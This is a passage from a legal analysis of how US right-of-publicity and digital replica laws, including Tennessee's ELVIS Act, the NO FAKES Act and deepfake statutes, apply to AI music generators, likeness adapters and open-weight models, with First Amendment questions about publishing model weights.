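Johnny Cash's estate sued Coca-Cola under the ELVIS Act in 2025 over an advertisement for which the company had hired a human sound-alike (Complete Music Update, *Johnny Cash estate uses ELVIS Act to sue Coke*). GW Law identifies the singer as Shawn Barker, a Cash tribute performer. The facts closely resemble those of *Midler* and *Waits*, and the case is about a finished recording.

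Two suits from 2026 concern a generative model, both against Suno, the music-generation company that GEMA sued in Munich. On 31 August the songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians filed a proposed class action in Massachusetts. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) relies on the publicity laws of many states, including Tennessee, and says the case is mainly about Suno's own conduct rather than its users'. The musicians allege that Suno encoded their identities in the model's weights and made it possible to retrieve each identity by entering the musician's name. When someone typed only "Guy Forsyth", the name of one plaintiff, Suno returned a blues song with that title. Suno has said that it blocks artists' names and does not use them to label its training data.

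If a court accepted that theory, it would matter greatly to open-weight developers, who publish the weights themselves. But the theory fits the tool provision badly, because the more musicians a model can imitate, the harder it is to say that imitating any one of them is its primary function. The plaintiffs seem aware of this difficulty. They list the provision's "primary purpose and knowledge requirement" among the extra elements that might keep the Tennessee claims from being decided together with the others, and they refer to the provision only "to the extent pled".

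Elvis Presley Enterprises, which controls the rights in Presley's identity, and several music publishers sued Suno in a California federal court on 6 November. *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s ELVIS Act* (So, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs submitted almost 50 recordings as examples of infringement, including songs with a voice they call "readily identifiable" as Presley's. They want damages, an injunction, and the destruction of unauthorised copies, including those in datasets. Vermeer (2026), in *Elvis Presley Enterprises Takes Suno to Court Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act*, considers this case narrower and more concrete than Isbell's, because a court can play the recordings.

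Suno said that it does not allow prompts for specific artists' names, in a statement quoted in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026). But the complaint alleges that as recently as October the service produced an Elvis-like vocal from lyrics containing his name, according to *Elvis Presley Enterprises Sues Suno Over Cloned Voice Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (Costa, 2026).

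Costa also writes that the suit relies on the Act's extension of liability to companies that supply tools. *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis written by ChatGPT-6, reports that the complaint invokes all three kinds of liability, including the tool provision. If so, Suno's obvious answer is that its product makes original music of every kind and was not built to imitate Presley.

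The plaintiffs could win without overcoming that answer. Suno runs its model on its own servers and delivers the songs to users, so a court could find that it made Presley's voice available to the public under the distribution rule. The developer of a downloadable model delivers no songs, so a plaintiff suing that developer would have to rely mainly on the tool provision. A victory over Suno on other grounds would leave that provision's meaning unsettled.

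### What the other state laws forbid

The law blog Byte Back counts eight states that have passed laws specifically on AI-generated replicas of a person's voice or likeness: Tennessee, California, Illinois, New York, Utah, Arkansas, Montana and Washington. Tennessee is the only one where Byte Back describes a claim against tool suppliers, although its overview does not go through every statute. The table sorts laws from four of these states by what they forbid.

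| What the law forbids | Examples | Does it reach the singer's adapter? |
|---|---|---|
| Vague contract terms that let an employer replace a performer with a replica | California's AB 2602; Illinois's Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act | No. She has no contract with the hobbyist |
| Unauthorised replicas of dead performers | New York's section 50-f; California's AB 1836 | No. She is alive |
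| Distributing an unauthorised replica | Tennessee's distribution rule; the Illinois Right of Publicity Act | Probably only the preview images |
| Supplying a tool made to imitate one person | Tennessee's tool provision | Yes, if Tennessee law applies |

The contract laws protect performers against employers and studios. They might free a singer from a vague clause in which she signed away her voice, but they don't help her against a hobbyist who copies it without any contract with her.

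New York's replica law, section 50-f, is narrow. According to the *Class Action Complaint*, it forbids using a dead performer's digital replica in an audiovisual work, a sound recording or a live musical performance if the user knows that the right holder has not authorised it. It covers only performers who lived in New York when they died and worked regularly in the profession. A person who uploads an adapter of a dead singer has not put a replica into any recording, so the estate would have a better claim against whoever used the file.

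New York added another law in December 2025, but it does not help the singer either. It requires advertisers to disclose the use of a "synthetic performer". According to Byte Back, this means a computer-generated figure that viewers cannot recognise as any real performer. A generated figure with the singer's face falls outside that definition because viewers would recognise her.

Illinois law comes closer to reaching the tool. Its Right of Publicity Act protects any attribute that identifies a person to an ordinary viewer or listener, and it treats fundraising as a commercial purpose, which could matter to a developer who demonstrates a celebrity's cloned voice to investors. Amendments that took effect in 2025 also impose liability on people who materially help someone else violate the Act after learning of the violation. That rule has no "primary purpose" test, so it might reach a model-sharing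 site that kept supplying the adapter after learning that a user was making unlawful advertisements with it. It would do little against a developer who learned of the stranger's advertisement after the download, because the developer would no longer be providing any help.

### Tools for making sexual images

The stranger might use the adapter to make a nude picture of the singer instead of an advertisement. Legislators have been readier to act against this use, and most of their laws deal with the picture. According to Morrison Foerster, for example, a separate Tennessee law lets people sue when someone discloses an intimate digital depiction of them without consent, and also allows prosecution. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act likewise deals with publication.

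California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, reaches beyond the images themselves. It lets the person depicted sue people who knowingly facilitate, or recklessly aid or abet, the making or disclosure of deepfake pornography. It also puts pressure on companies that keep supplying what it calls a "deepfake pornography service" after receiving evidence of what the service does. That term fits a website or app that undresses people in uploaded photographs better than it fits a file, since a copy of an adapter on a user's computer is not a service that anyone provides.

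The rule on aiding and abetting does not depend on that term, so it may be more useful against downloads. A hobbyist who posted the singer's adapter with nude preview images would have trouble denying recklessness, and would probably be liable for the previews anyway. A developer who published a general-purpose model with no sexual examples would be much harder to hold liable.

In 2025, Minnesota legislators considered a bill aimed more directly at software. As introduced, it would have imposed civil penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use of a tool that makes clothed people appear nude. The inclusion of downloads shows that legislators can write a rule that covers files. Developers who publish weights would still have trouble complying with such a rule, because they cannot disable one use of the weights for people in one state.

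Congress has not enacted the DEFIANCE Act, which would give people depicted in sexually explicit deepfakes a federal right to sue. The Senate passed it on 13 January 2026. It had stalled in the House by mid-November, when Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol to press for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill* (2026). Unless the House passes it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

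Even if enacted, the bill would not fill the gap. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a summary of the bill, lists the possible defendants as people who knowingly made the image, shared it, requested and received it, or held it intending to share it. The list does not include software suppliers, and Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January* notes that the bill would not make platforms liable either. If the singer could find the stranger, she could sue him for $150,000, or $250,000 in a case connected with assault, stalking or harassment.

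### What a "primary purpose" test misses

Tennessee's test works best against files whose makers have advertised what the files are for. An adapter with the singer's name on it is easy to find and judge. A general-purpose model that somebody uses to make the same picture is outside the provision, even though the singer suffers the same harm. This difference will matter more as general models improve, because if a model can copy a face accurately from one photograph, the stranger no longer needs the hobbyist, who is the law's clearest target.

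The word "particular" could also create a loophole. Suppose the hobbyist trained one adapter on fifty singers. Imitating any one of them would not be its primary purpose, yet the adapter would be more objectionable than one trained on a single singer. A judge would probably read "a particular, identifiable individual" to include each of the fifty, since the hobbyist selected them all by name. That reading is harder to accept for five thousand people, and at some point it would cover a general-purpose model trained on captioned pictures of celebrities, but the statute sets no cutoff.

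A legislature could drop the test and forbid any tool capable of producing an unauthorised likeness. Such a law would cover general-purpose models, cameras, photo-editing programs, film studios' face-replacement software, and speech programs that let patients keep their own voices after an illness. No developer could get consent from everyone the tool might depict, so the only safe course would be not to release it. The Supreme Court avoided a similar result for video recorders in *Sony*.

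A test based on actual use suits open weights badly. Liability would depend on what strangers later do with a downloadable model, which its publisher may never learn. A developer could also be liable even if the model had mostly lawful uses when it was released.

The objection to a "capable of" rule is therefore strong, and it justifies some version of the purpose test for general-purpose models. It is much weaker for person-specific files. A ban on supplying an adapter of a real woman without her consent leaves photo editors and general image models on the market, though it may still raise free-speech objections. Tennessee's provision makes roughly this distinction, so the singer has no claim under it when the stranger needs only a general-purpose model and a clip from an interview.

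## What would the NO FAKES Act change for openly released models?

Tennessee's tool provision covers an adapter made to imitate one singer, but not a general-purpose model that can imitate anyone. The Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act, a U.S. Senate bill that Congress has not passed, would make much the same distinction nationwide. It would give every individual a federal right over realistic computer-made imitations of their voice and appearance. It would also forbid supplying certain tools and expressly protect people who supply other tools.

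Senators introduced the current version, S. 4591, on 20 May 2026. On 24 June, the Judiciary Committee reported a substitute that replaced the whole text. The version discussed here is that substitute, which is printed after the struck-out original in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026).

### A right and two forbidden acts

The bill defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated, "highly realistic" representation that is readily identifiable as someone's voice or appearance. It must be part of a recording, image, film or transmission in which the person did not actually perform or appear, or that materially alters a real performance. The stranger's advertisement is clearly a replica, but the adapter is not, because a file of numbers is neither a picture nor a recording. Against the adapter, the singer would have to rely on the bill's provisions on tools.

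The Act would make the right to authorise replicas a form of property that a living person could license but not sell. A licence could last at most ten years and would have to be in writing, with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A singer's remark to an interviewer that fans were welcome to clone her would not be a valid licence. Her heirs would hold the right for ten years after her death. They could then renew it every five years, until 70 years after her death, as long as they kept using her voice or likeness.

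Two kinds of conduct would lead to liability. Paragraph (c)(2)(A) covers making an unauthorised replica available to the public, whether or not anyone profits. Paragraph (c)(2)(B), the tool provision, covers supplying a product or service that meets any one of three tests:

- The design test covers a product "primarily designed" to produce unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals".
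- The use test covers a product with "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from producing such replicas.
- The marketing test covers a product that the supplier, or somebody working with the supplier, promotes as designed to produce them.

These tests follow section 1201 of the U.S. Copyright Act almost word for word. Congress enacted that section in 1998 to stop people from supplying tools that break the digital locks on films, games and software. The section also applies to free tools. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against a website that had posted DeCSS, a free program for decrypting DVDs. If a court followed this precedent, offering the adapter for free would not excuse the hobbyist.

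The bill is narrower than section 1201 in two ways. Section 1201 also forbids manufacturing a tool, whereas the bill would let the hobbyist train an adapter and keep it. Section 1201 covers any "component, or part thereof", while the bill refers only to a "product or service". The hobbyist could argue that an adapter is a component rather than a product because it produces nothing by itself. That argument would probably fail, since people upload and download adapters as separate items. It would be weaker under Tennessee's broader wording.

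### The singer's claims

If the bill became law, the singer would not have to live in Tennessee to sue over the adapter. The adapter meets the design test because the hobbyist trained it to produce one woman's face. It probably meets the use test too, and a download page with her name in the title would satisfy the marketing test. The bill's phrase "individual or individuals" also plainly covers an adapter trained on fifty named singers, which Tennessee's law might not cover.

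If the hobbyist called the file "blonde vocalist 3" instead, the marketing test would be harder to meet. The singer could still rely on the design test, because the hobbyist identified her by choosing thirty photographs of her.

The hobbyist could also argue that the law authorises what the adapter is for, since the tool provision covers only products for making replicas without the authorisation of the individual, the right holder "or the law". In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015), a copyright case about a home video, the Ninth Circuit held that the law "authorizes" fair use. By analogy, the hobbyist could say the adapter is for making parodies, which the bill excludes from liability, or private pictures, which it does not forbid. The parody argument might help someone who had presented the adapter as a tool for satire. The argument about private pictures is too broad, because any tool can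 make pictures that nobody else sees, and the tool provision would then cover almost nothing.

The developer of the general-purpose model has much stronger protection. Under paragraph (d)(1)(A), nobody is "directly or secondarily liable" for a public replica merely because they supplied a product, unless the tool provision covers that product. The developer would not be liable for the stranger's advertisement, even after the singer's lawyers had warned that people were misusing the model. The Supreme Court reached a similar result for copyright in *Cox*, but that rule depends on the supplier's intent. The bill would protect even a developer who privately expected users to make deepfakes, as long as the model met none of the three tests.

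A developer could lose that protection through careless marketing. If a launch video promoted the model as a way to make the singer perform anything, the video would be a public replica, and the model might meet the marketing test. The singer could then sue over both the video and the supply of the model. She would still have to show separately that the developer was responsible for what users made.

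The use test creates a less obvious risk for non-commercial models. A researcher who releases a general-purpose model for non-commercial use might struggle to name a "commercially significant" purpose for it. A literal reading of the test could then cover the model because some people use it to imitate celebrities. A court would probably reject that reading, since the model's main uses would not involve any specifically identified person. The drafters could have avoided the problem by leaving out the word "commercially".

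The stranger would violate the bill by posting the picture as an advertisement or reposting the adapter, but not by making the picture at home. Downloading the adapter should not be a violation either. A plaintiff might argue that "importing" in the tool provision covers a download from a foreign site, but the provision's list of verbs ends with "or otherwise making available to the public", which suggests that all of them concern supply to others.

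The stranger could also use a general speech model to clone the singer's voice from an interview clip. Tennessee's provision refers to an "identifiable" individual, and the singer could at least argue that every voice sample comes from one. The federal bill requires a "specifically identified" individual, and nobody had identified her when the developer released the model, because the stranger does that later by supplying the clip. The speech model therefore probably falls outside the bill's tool provision, unless its developer promoted it as a way to imitate her.

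### Knowledge and prompt removal

An individual, or a company that is not an online service, would be liable only if they knew, or wilfully avoided knowing, that the material was an unauthorised replica or a forbidden tool. The hobbyist knows what the adapter does and never asked the singer's permission. Someone who reposted it under an uninformative name, without trying it, could more plausibly claim not to have known what it was.

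The exclusion in paragraph (c)(4)(G) might help the hobbyist more. It protects people who, once they have actual knowledge of a violation, remove the material "as soon as technologically and practically feasible". Suppose the singer's lawyers write to the hobbyist six weeks after the upload, and the hobbyist deletes the page the same day. The hobbyist would say the letter was the first sign that the singer objected. The singer would reply that the hobbyist knew all the relevant facts on the first day and left the file up for six weeks.

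Her reading fits the text better because the exclusion depends on when the hobbyist knew of the violation, not on when somebody complained. If courts adopted the hobbyist's reading, an uploader could distribute adapters of real people until those people noticed, then delete the pages and owe nothing.

Either way, the exclusion requires only what is feasible. The hobbyist can delete the page but cannot remove copies from other people's computers. The singer could therefore lose her claim for damages while strangers are still using the file.

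### What model-sharing sites would have to do

Section 230 of the Communications Act generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. It makes an exception for intellectual property law, and the bill would classify the new right as intellectual property. Sites would therefore lose that protection for replicas and forbidden tools. The bill would instead give them a safe harbour, which protects online services from liability if they follow a notice-and-takedown procedure.

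The strictest duties apply to a website that "predominantly provides public access to user uploaded material". The bill defines user uploaded material as "a video, image, audio file, or other similar material" that a consumer places on the service. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as limited to things like those before it, so they might decide that a file of weights, which is not very similar to a video, does not qualify. Many people also upload models for companies or research groups, not as consumers. The bill's requirement that sites act on notices about tools doesn't settle whether model files are covered, because it would still have a purpose for app stores if they were not.

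A site that also displays large galleries of its users' pictures, as Civitai does, could fall into the strict category because of the pictures alone. Hugging Face might fall outside that category. If so, it could still obtain the safe harbour by registering an agent with the Copyright Office to receive complaints and adopting a policy of closing repeat violators' accounts. If it did not register, it would be liable only for violations it knew about, and could rely on the exclusion for prompt removal.

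To have the adapter removed, the singer would send the site's agent a signed notice identifying herself, giving the file's location, and stating in good faith that it was a forbidden tool. The site would then have to remove the product "specifically identified" in the notice as soon as feasible. With a copy of that notice and a sworn declaration, she could also ask a court clerk for a subpoena requiring the site to disclose what it knew about the uploader's identity. In *NO FAKES, Real Censorship*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra (2026) objects that no judge would examine the claim first, which could expose anonymous critics and whistleblowers.

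For a picture or recording, a site in the strict category would also have a stay-down duty. After the notice, it would have to remove any new user upload of the "work embodying" the replica if the upload matched the original's digital fingerprint. A fingerprint is an identifier computed from a file, such as the short code a hash function produces. The site could choose the fingerprinting technique.

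This duty does not cover tools. If the hobbyist uploaded the same adapter from a new account, the singer would have to find it and send another notice. Extending the duty to adapters would achieve little if sites used ordinary hashes, because changing one number in the adapter would change its hash.

### Would fingerprinting outlaw open models?

The NO FAKES Act would require only certain online services to match fingerprints, and only after they receive a notice about a particular replica. Apart from these duties after a notice, the bill states that services need not monitor what users post. A developer who posts weights on Hugging Face does not run that service. The text therefore does not support the claim, made online by some users of open-weight models, that the fingerprinting requirement would in effect outlaw those models because no developer can fingerprint what strangers generate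 at home.

*The NO FAKES Act Has Changed*, Techdirt's republication of criticism by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected that the 2025 version would require services to keep tools as well as replicas from being uploaded again. The 2026 substitute imposes no such duty for tools. The article's better point was its warning that rights holders could target developers on the basis of "a bare allegation".

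Someone could send Hugging Face a notice alleging that a general-purpose model was a forbidden tool. The allegation would be wrong, but a cautious site might remove the model anyway, because removal would protect it from liability. The bill's safeguards would do little for the developer. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents material as an unauthorised replica owes at least $25,000, but this penalty does not cover falsely calling something a forbidden tool.

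The developer could send a counter-notification, signed in front of a notary. The counter-notification's standard assertions also concern replicas, so the developer would have to rely on its general reference to other legal defences. The site could then choose to restore the model, but only after at least 14 days. A large host could safely refuse a plainly wrong notice about a well-known model, since supplying the model would not violate the bill. A developer with an obscure model would have more reason to worry that the host would comply.

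Inserra gives a different example, a tool that animates photographs without approval from everyone in them. He argues that anyone pictured could file a notice against the tool "and get it shut down". The tool provision would not justify that result, because the program animates whatever photograph a user supplies and its maker did not design it to imitate any specifically identified person. The maker would be at risk only if it promoted the tool as a way to animate a named individual.

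Inserra also writes that building a tool "capable of making" an unauthorised likeness would become illegal, but paragraph (d)(1)(A) protects suppliers of such tools unless they meet one of the three tests. His example better illustrates the risk of mistaken takedowns, because an app store might remove the program without studying the statute.

Compliance would still cost platforms money. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include technology companies, criticised the 2025 version as a "de facto notice-and-staydown standard". It estimated a platform's first-year costs at $1.64 million, compared with $8.7 million in total capital for a typical early-stage start-up. That estimate appears to include work on material users had already uploaded. The substitute's stay-down duty covers only copies uploaded after a notice, so complying should cost less than searching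 the whole catalogue.

### Damages

A successful plaintiff would receive either a fixed sum, which depends on who the defendant is, or her actual damages plus the defendant's profits from the violation, whichever was greater.

| Defendant | For each picture, recording or other work containing a replica | For each forbidden tool |
|---|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| An online service that made a good-faith effort to comply | $25,000 | $25,000 |
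| An online service that made no such effort | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 | $750,000 |
| Any other company or organisation | $25,000 | $25,000 |

The singer could therefore recover $5,000 from the hobbyist without proving any loss, compared with $750 under California's section 3344. If she won, the hobbyist would also have to pay her reasonable lawyers' fees. A winning defendant would recover fees only if the singer had sued in bad faith. The hobbyist could not avoid liability by labelling the adapter as unauthorised or AI-generated. However, the fixed sum for a tool does not increase with the number of downloads.

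An individual who uploaded 975 adapters after enactment, each imitating a different person, would face 975 × $5,000, or $4.875 million, in damages. The money is owed to the injured party in each case, so if only the singer sued, she would get $5,000 for her adapter, unless she could prove greater losses. A model-sharing site that ignored valid notices about all 975 files and made no good-faith effort to comply would face 975 × $750,000, or about $731 million.

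A site devoted to celebrity adapters might owe less than that. The bill's definition of "online service" excludes any website whose primary function is to supply forbidden tools. Such a site would lose the safe harbour, but it would owe $25,000 per tool, the rate in the table's last row. A court could add punitive damages for wilful violations, which might make up some of the difference.

Liability would apply only to conduct after the date of enactment, and the Act would take effect 180 days after that date. Uploaders might still be liable for adapters they posted before the Act, because leaving an adapter online could count as continuing to make it available to the public.

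### Which state laws would survive?

The bill would override state-law claims over digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness "in an expressive work", a term it does not define. An advertisement for diet pills is probably not an expressive work, so the singer could still sue the stranger under section 3344.

Even for expressive works, the Act would preserve state claims about replicas if the claims already existed on 2 January 2025. It would also preserve claims under state laws specifically about sexually explicit or election-related replicas. A separate clause preserves claims for supplying a product "capable of producing" replicas, with the same cutoff date. Tennessee's tool provision took effect in July 2024, so it would survive. The Illinois rule on materially helping violators took effect on 1 January 2025, one day before the cutoff, and should survive too. California's AB 621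 came later, but it concerns deepfake pornography, so the exception for sexually explicit replicas should protect it.

It is less clear what would happen if another state copied Tennessee's tool provision in 2027. Supplying an adapter does not put a replica into an expressive work, so the federal bill might not override the new law. But the bill preserves older tool laws, which would be unnecessary if it didn't threaten such laws, so a court might infer that Congress meant to displace later ones. That reading fits the sponsors' description of the bill. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, a press release from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, lists "preempting future state laws regulating digital replicas" among the bill's effects.

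Developers of general-purpose models would not get a single national rule, because the protection in paragraph (d)(1)(A) covers only liability under the federal Act. A singer could still sue under an older state law, and a court could interpret that law more broadly than the federal tool provision. This partly supports the complaint by NetChoice, a technology industry group, that the bill "fails to deliver the uniform national standard its sponsors promised", according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

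### The bill in the Senate

The law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* counts four versions: a discussion draft in 2023 and bills in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The current bill has a House companion, H.R. 8915. The main Senate sponsors are Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee.

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, as McDermott reported in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). Roll Call reported that the committee decided by voice vote and that, despite the unanimous approval, senators Ted Cruz, Mike Lee, Eric Schmitt and Alex Padilla voiced concerns, mostly about free speech. Padilla also wanted the bill's duties to be better tailored to streaming services, video-game developers and platforms of different sizes.

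At the same meeting, the committee added a limit on liability for coincidental resemblance. It protects someone who publishes a generated face that matches a real person's by chance, if that person is not publicly recognised or their likeness has no commercial value. This could matter to ordinary users of general-purpose models, who have no practical way to check whether a generated face matches a real person's.

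The actors' union SAG-AFTRA published an open letter supporting the bill, with more than 16,000 signatures. The Recording Industry Association of America also backed it, and its *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026) points to support in the White House's legislative framework for AI. Roll Call lists TikTok and YouTube among the supporters, although both would have to remove replicas under the bill. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Trendacosta (2026) argued in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms.

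Blackburn also tried to make the bill part of a larger package with the White House that would have included children's online safety rules and limits on state AI laws. On 30 September she asked the Senate to pass the NO FAKES Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips a formal vote but that any senator can block. Cruz objected. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relied on reporting by Politico, he asked whether the bill might reach satire from sites like The Onion or the AI-generated images that President Trump shares on social media. Cruz offered to work with Blackburn on the text.

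Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and would help stop online scams that would be illegal offline. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is" and pointed to the hearings and committee work senators had already completed. The exclusions for satire and parody partly address Cruz's question about The Onion, but they apply only to "bona fide" uses "consistent with the public interest", so people could still dispute whether a particular joke qualifies. Cruz's reported objections concerned the rule on public replicas, not the tool provision.

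Cruz's objection blocked passage by unanimous consent but did not defeat the bill. Senate leaders could schedule an ordinary vote, but that would take floor time, and opponents could force the sponsors to find 60 votes to end debate. Like the DEFIANCE Act, the bill will lapse unless both the House and Senate pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

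## How far does freedom of speech limit these laws?

The First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution protects speech from government restriction. It also applies when one private person sues another over speech, because the plaintiff is asking a court to enforce a law. If the singer sued, the stranger could argue that the fake picture is protected speech, and the hobbyist could argue the same about publishing the adapter. A court could accept one argument and reject the other, for example by protecting a satirical picture but letting a state restrict the adapter used to make it.

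The outcome often depends on how strictly a court examines the law.

| Level of scrutiny | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | The law singles out speech because of its topic or message | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |
| Intermediate | The law has another target and restricts speech only incidentally | An important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and a burden not much greater than necessary |
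| Little or none | The speech belongs to an unprotected category, such as fraud, defamation, obscenity or false advertising | That the speech really belongs to that category |

Most laws fail strict scrutiny, but many survive intermediate scrutiny. In right-of-publicity cases, courts have often used their own tests instead to weigh the plaintiff's rights against the defendant's.

### When is a replica protected speech?

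The Supreme Court has decided only one right-of-publicity case, *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977). Hugo Zacchini performed as a human cannonball at a county fair in Ohio. A television reporter filmed his entire act of about 15 seconds after Zacchini had asked him not to, and the station showed it on the news. The Court held 5–4 that the First Amendment did not entitle the station to broadcast a performer's whole act without his consent. The majority reasoned that people would be less willing to pay for the act if they could watch it free on television.

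That reasoning helps the singer most if a cloned voice competes with her own recordings. But the station took Zacchini's actual performance, whereas a clone can sing something she never sang. The case helps her even less against a fake photograph of her at a political rally, because the photograph does not replace anything she sells.

The California Supreme Court created the best-known test for expressive works in *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001). Saderup sold prints and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of the comedy act the Three Stooges without permission from the company that owned their publicity rights. The court asked whether the likeness was one of the raw materials of an original work or "the very sum and substance" of it. If the artist has added enough to transform the likeness, the First Amendment protects the work. In close cases, a court can also ask whether the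 work's value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame. Saderup lost because he had used his skill to make conventional portraits. The court thought Andy Warhol's silkscreens of celebrities might pass the test, since viewers could read them as comments on fame.

The diet-pill advertisement would get little protection, even if it had artistic merit, because it falsely implies that the singer recommends the product. The portraits on the adapter's download page resemble Saderup's drawings because the hobbyist aimed to copy the singer's face accurately, however much work the training took. A picture that showed her as a plaster saint to mock her fans would have a much better claim to protection.

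Two federal appeals courts applied the test to video games in 2013. In *Hart v. Electronic Arts*, Ryan Hart, a former college quarterback, sued over a football game that included a player with his physical features, jersey number and playing statistics. The company argued that users could change the player's appearance. The Third Circuit rejected that defence, reasoning that otherwise a company could copy anyone's likeness and escape liability by adding an editing feature. The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in a suit by another quarterback, Sam Keller, and noted that the game showed him doing what had made him famous. Both courts were divided, and the dissenting judges would have considered the creativity of the whole game instead of one player in it.

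These rulings make it harder for the hobbyist to argue that users might transform the singer's face, because the adapter supplies the face ready-made, as the football games did. The developer of a general-purpose model is in a different position, having prepared no likeness of her for users to edit.

Applied literally, the test would threaten realistic films about real people. In *De Havilland v. FX Networks* (2018), a California appeal court held that the First Amendment protected a television drama in which an actress portrayed the film star Olivia de Havilland without her permission. A filmmaker who used a digital replica instead of an actress could cite that case. The singer would answer that viewers know an actress is playing a part but may mistake a replica for the real person.

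### The rulings on election deepfakes

In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody that used a cloned voice to make Kamala Harris call herself "the ultimate diversity hire". According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by his lawyers, California's governor denounced the video and then signed two bills on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued within minutes of the signing.

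One of the laws, AB 2839, restricted realistic but false election media likely to harm a candidate's prospects or undermine confidence in an election. Anyone who received such material could sue. Parody was exempt only if it carried a disclaimer. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that the law violated the First Amendment. He considered it viewpoint discrimination because it penalised false depictions that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one.

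California argued that AB 2839 resembled existing rules on fraud and defamation. Mendez disagreed because the law did not require actual injury or proof that the content had deceived anyone. He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in fair elections, and mentioned robocalls that imitated Joe Biden and told people in New Hampshire not to vote. But he held that the state could have used narrower means, such as forbidding false statements about when and where to vote, or allowing lawsuits only by candidates who were actually harmed.

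Parts of this reasoning favour likeness laws. Mendez objected most strongly to letting almost anyone sue, whereas a likeness claim generally belongs to the person depicted or someone who holds that person's rights. He also mentioned privacy lawsuits as an existing, less restrictive remedy. But he noted that exceptions to the First Amendment usually require a tangible harm or a material benefit to the speaker. California's section 3344 fits fairly well because it covers commercial uses. Tennessee's distribution rule and the NO FAKES Act are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because both cover replicas that nobody profits from.

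Mendez also blocked the other law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes after users reported them. He held that Section 230's protection for websites overrode the California law, so he did not reach the First Amendment claim (*Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp*, 2026). California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which received the challengers' briefs in March 2026 and does not appear to have ruled yet.

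Minnesota's law has fared better, but no court has upheld it against the free-speech objection. The law makes it an offence to spread certain deepfakes within 90 days before an election without the consent of the person depicted, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, asked for an order suspending the law during their lawsuit, but the Eighth Circuit refused on 9 February 2026. Franson had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Moreno's *8th Circ. Lets Stand Minn. Law Banning Election Deepfakes* (2026) reported that Kohls lacked standing, the legal right to bring the challenge.

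X Corp., which runs the social network X, separately challenged the Minnesota law. The trial court put X's constitutional claims on hold during the Kohls appeal, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December 2025 a judge denied X an early ruling in its favor because the company had not shown that the law could harm it, as Weld (2025) reported in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*.

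### Is publishing weights speech?

None of those election cases involved model files. The hobbyist's lawyers would rely instead on older cases about computer code, starting with 1990s cases about encryption software.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the State Department refused him the export licence he needed. In 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel held that his source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was protected expression because cryptographers used it to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The panel did not extend this protection to object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the dispute ended before the rehearing. Rozenshtein (2024) explains in *There Is No General First Amendment Right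 to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the opinion has no legal force, although other courts still cite it.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment covers source code, but said that courts should consider what the code can do when they assess the government's reasons for regulating it. In *Corley*, the 2001 case about the DVD-decryption program, the Second Circuit accepted that the program could communicate ideas to programmers. But it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the order against posting the program, because the order targeted the program's ability to unlock films.

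The argument that code is speech is a weaker defence than it sounds. The law professor Kyle Langvardt wrote in 2023 that courts apply intermediate scrutiny when a law interferes with expression only incidentally, as it had in every case except *Bernstein*, and that in those cases the government had "never once failed to clear the bar" (quoted in Silva, *Expressive Software Development*, 2026).

No American court appears to have decided whether publishing model weights is protected speech. Rozenshtein argues that it generally is not. People use source code to explain ideas, but even a skilled engineer cannot understand weights by reading their billions of numbers. Weights are mainly used to make a computer do something. Researchers can learn from weights by analysing them with software, but Rozenshtein replies, borrowing from another law professor, Orin Kerr, that you can also learn how a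 padlock works by taking it apart, yet selling padlocks is not speech.

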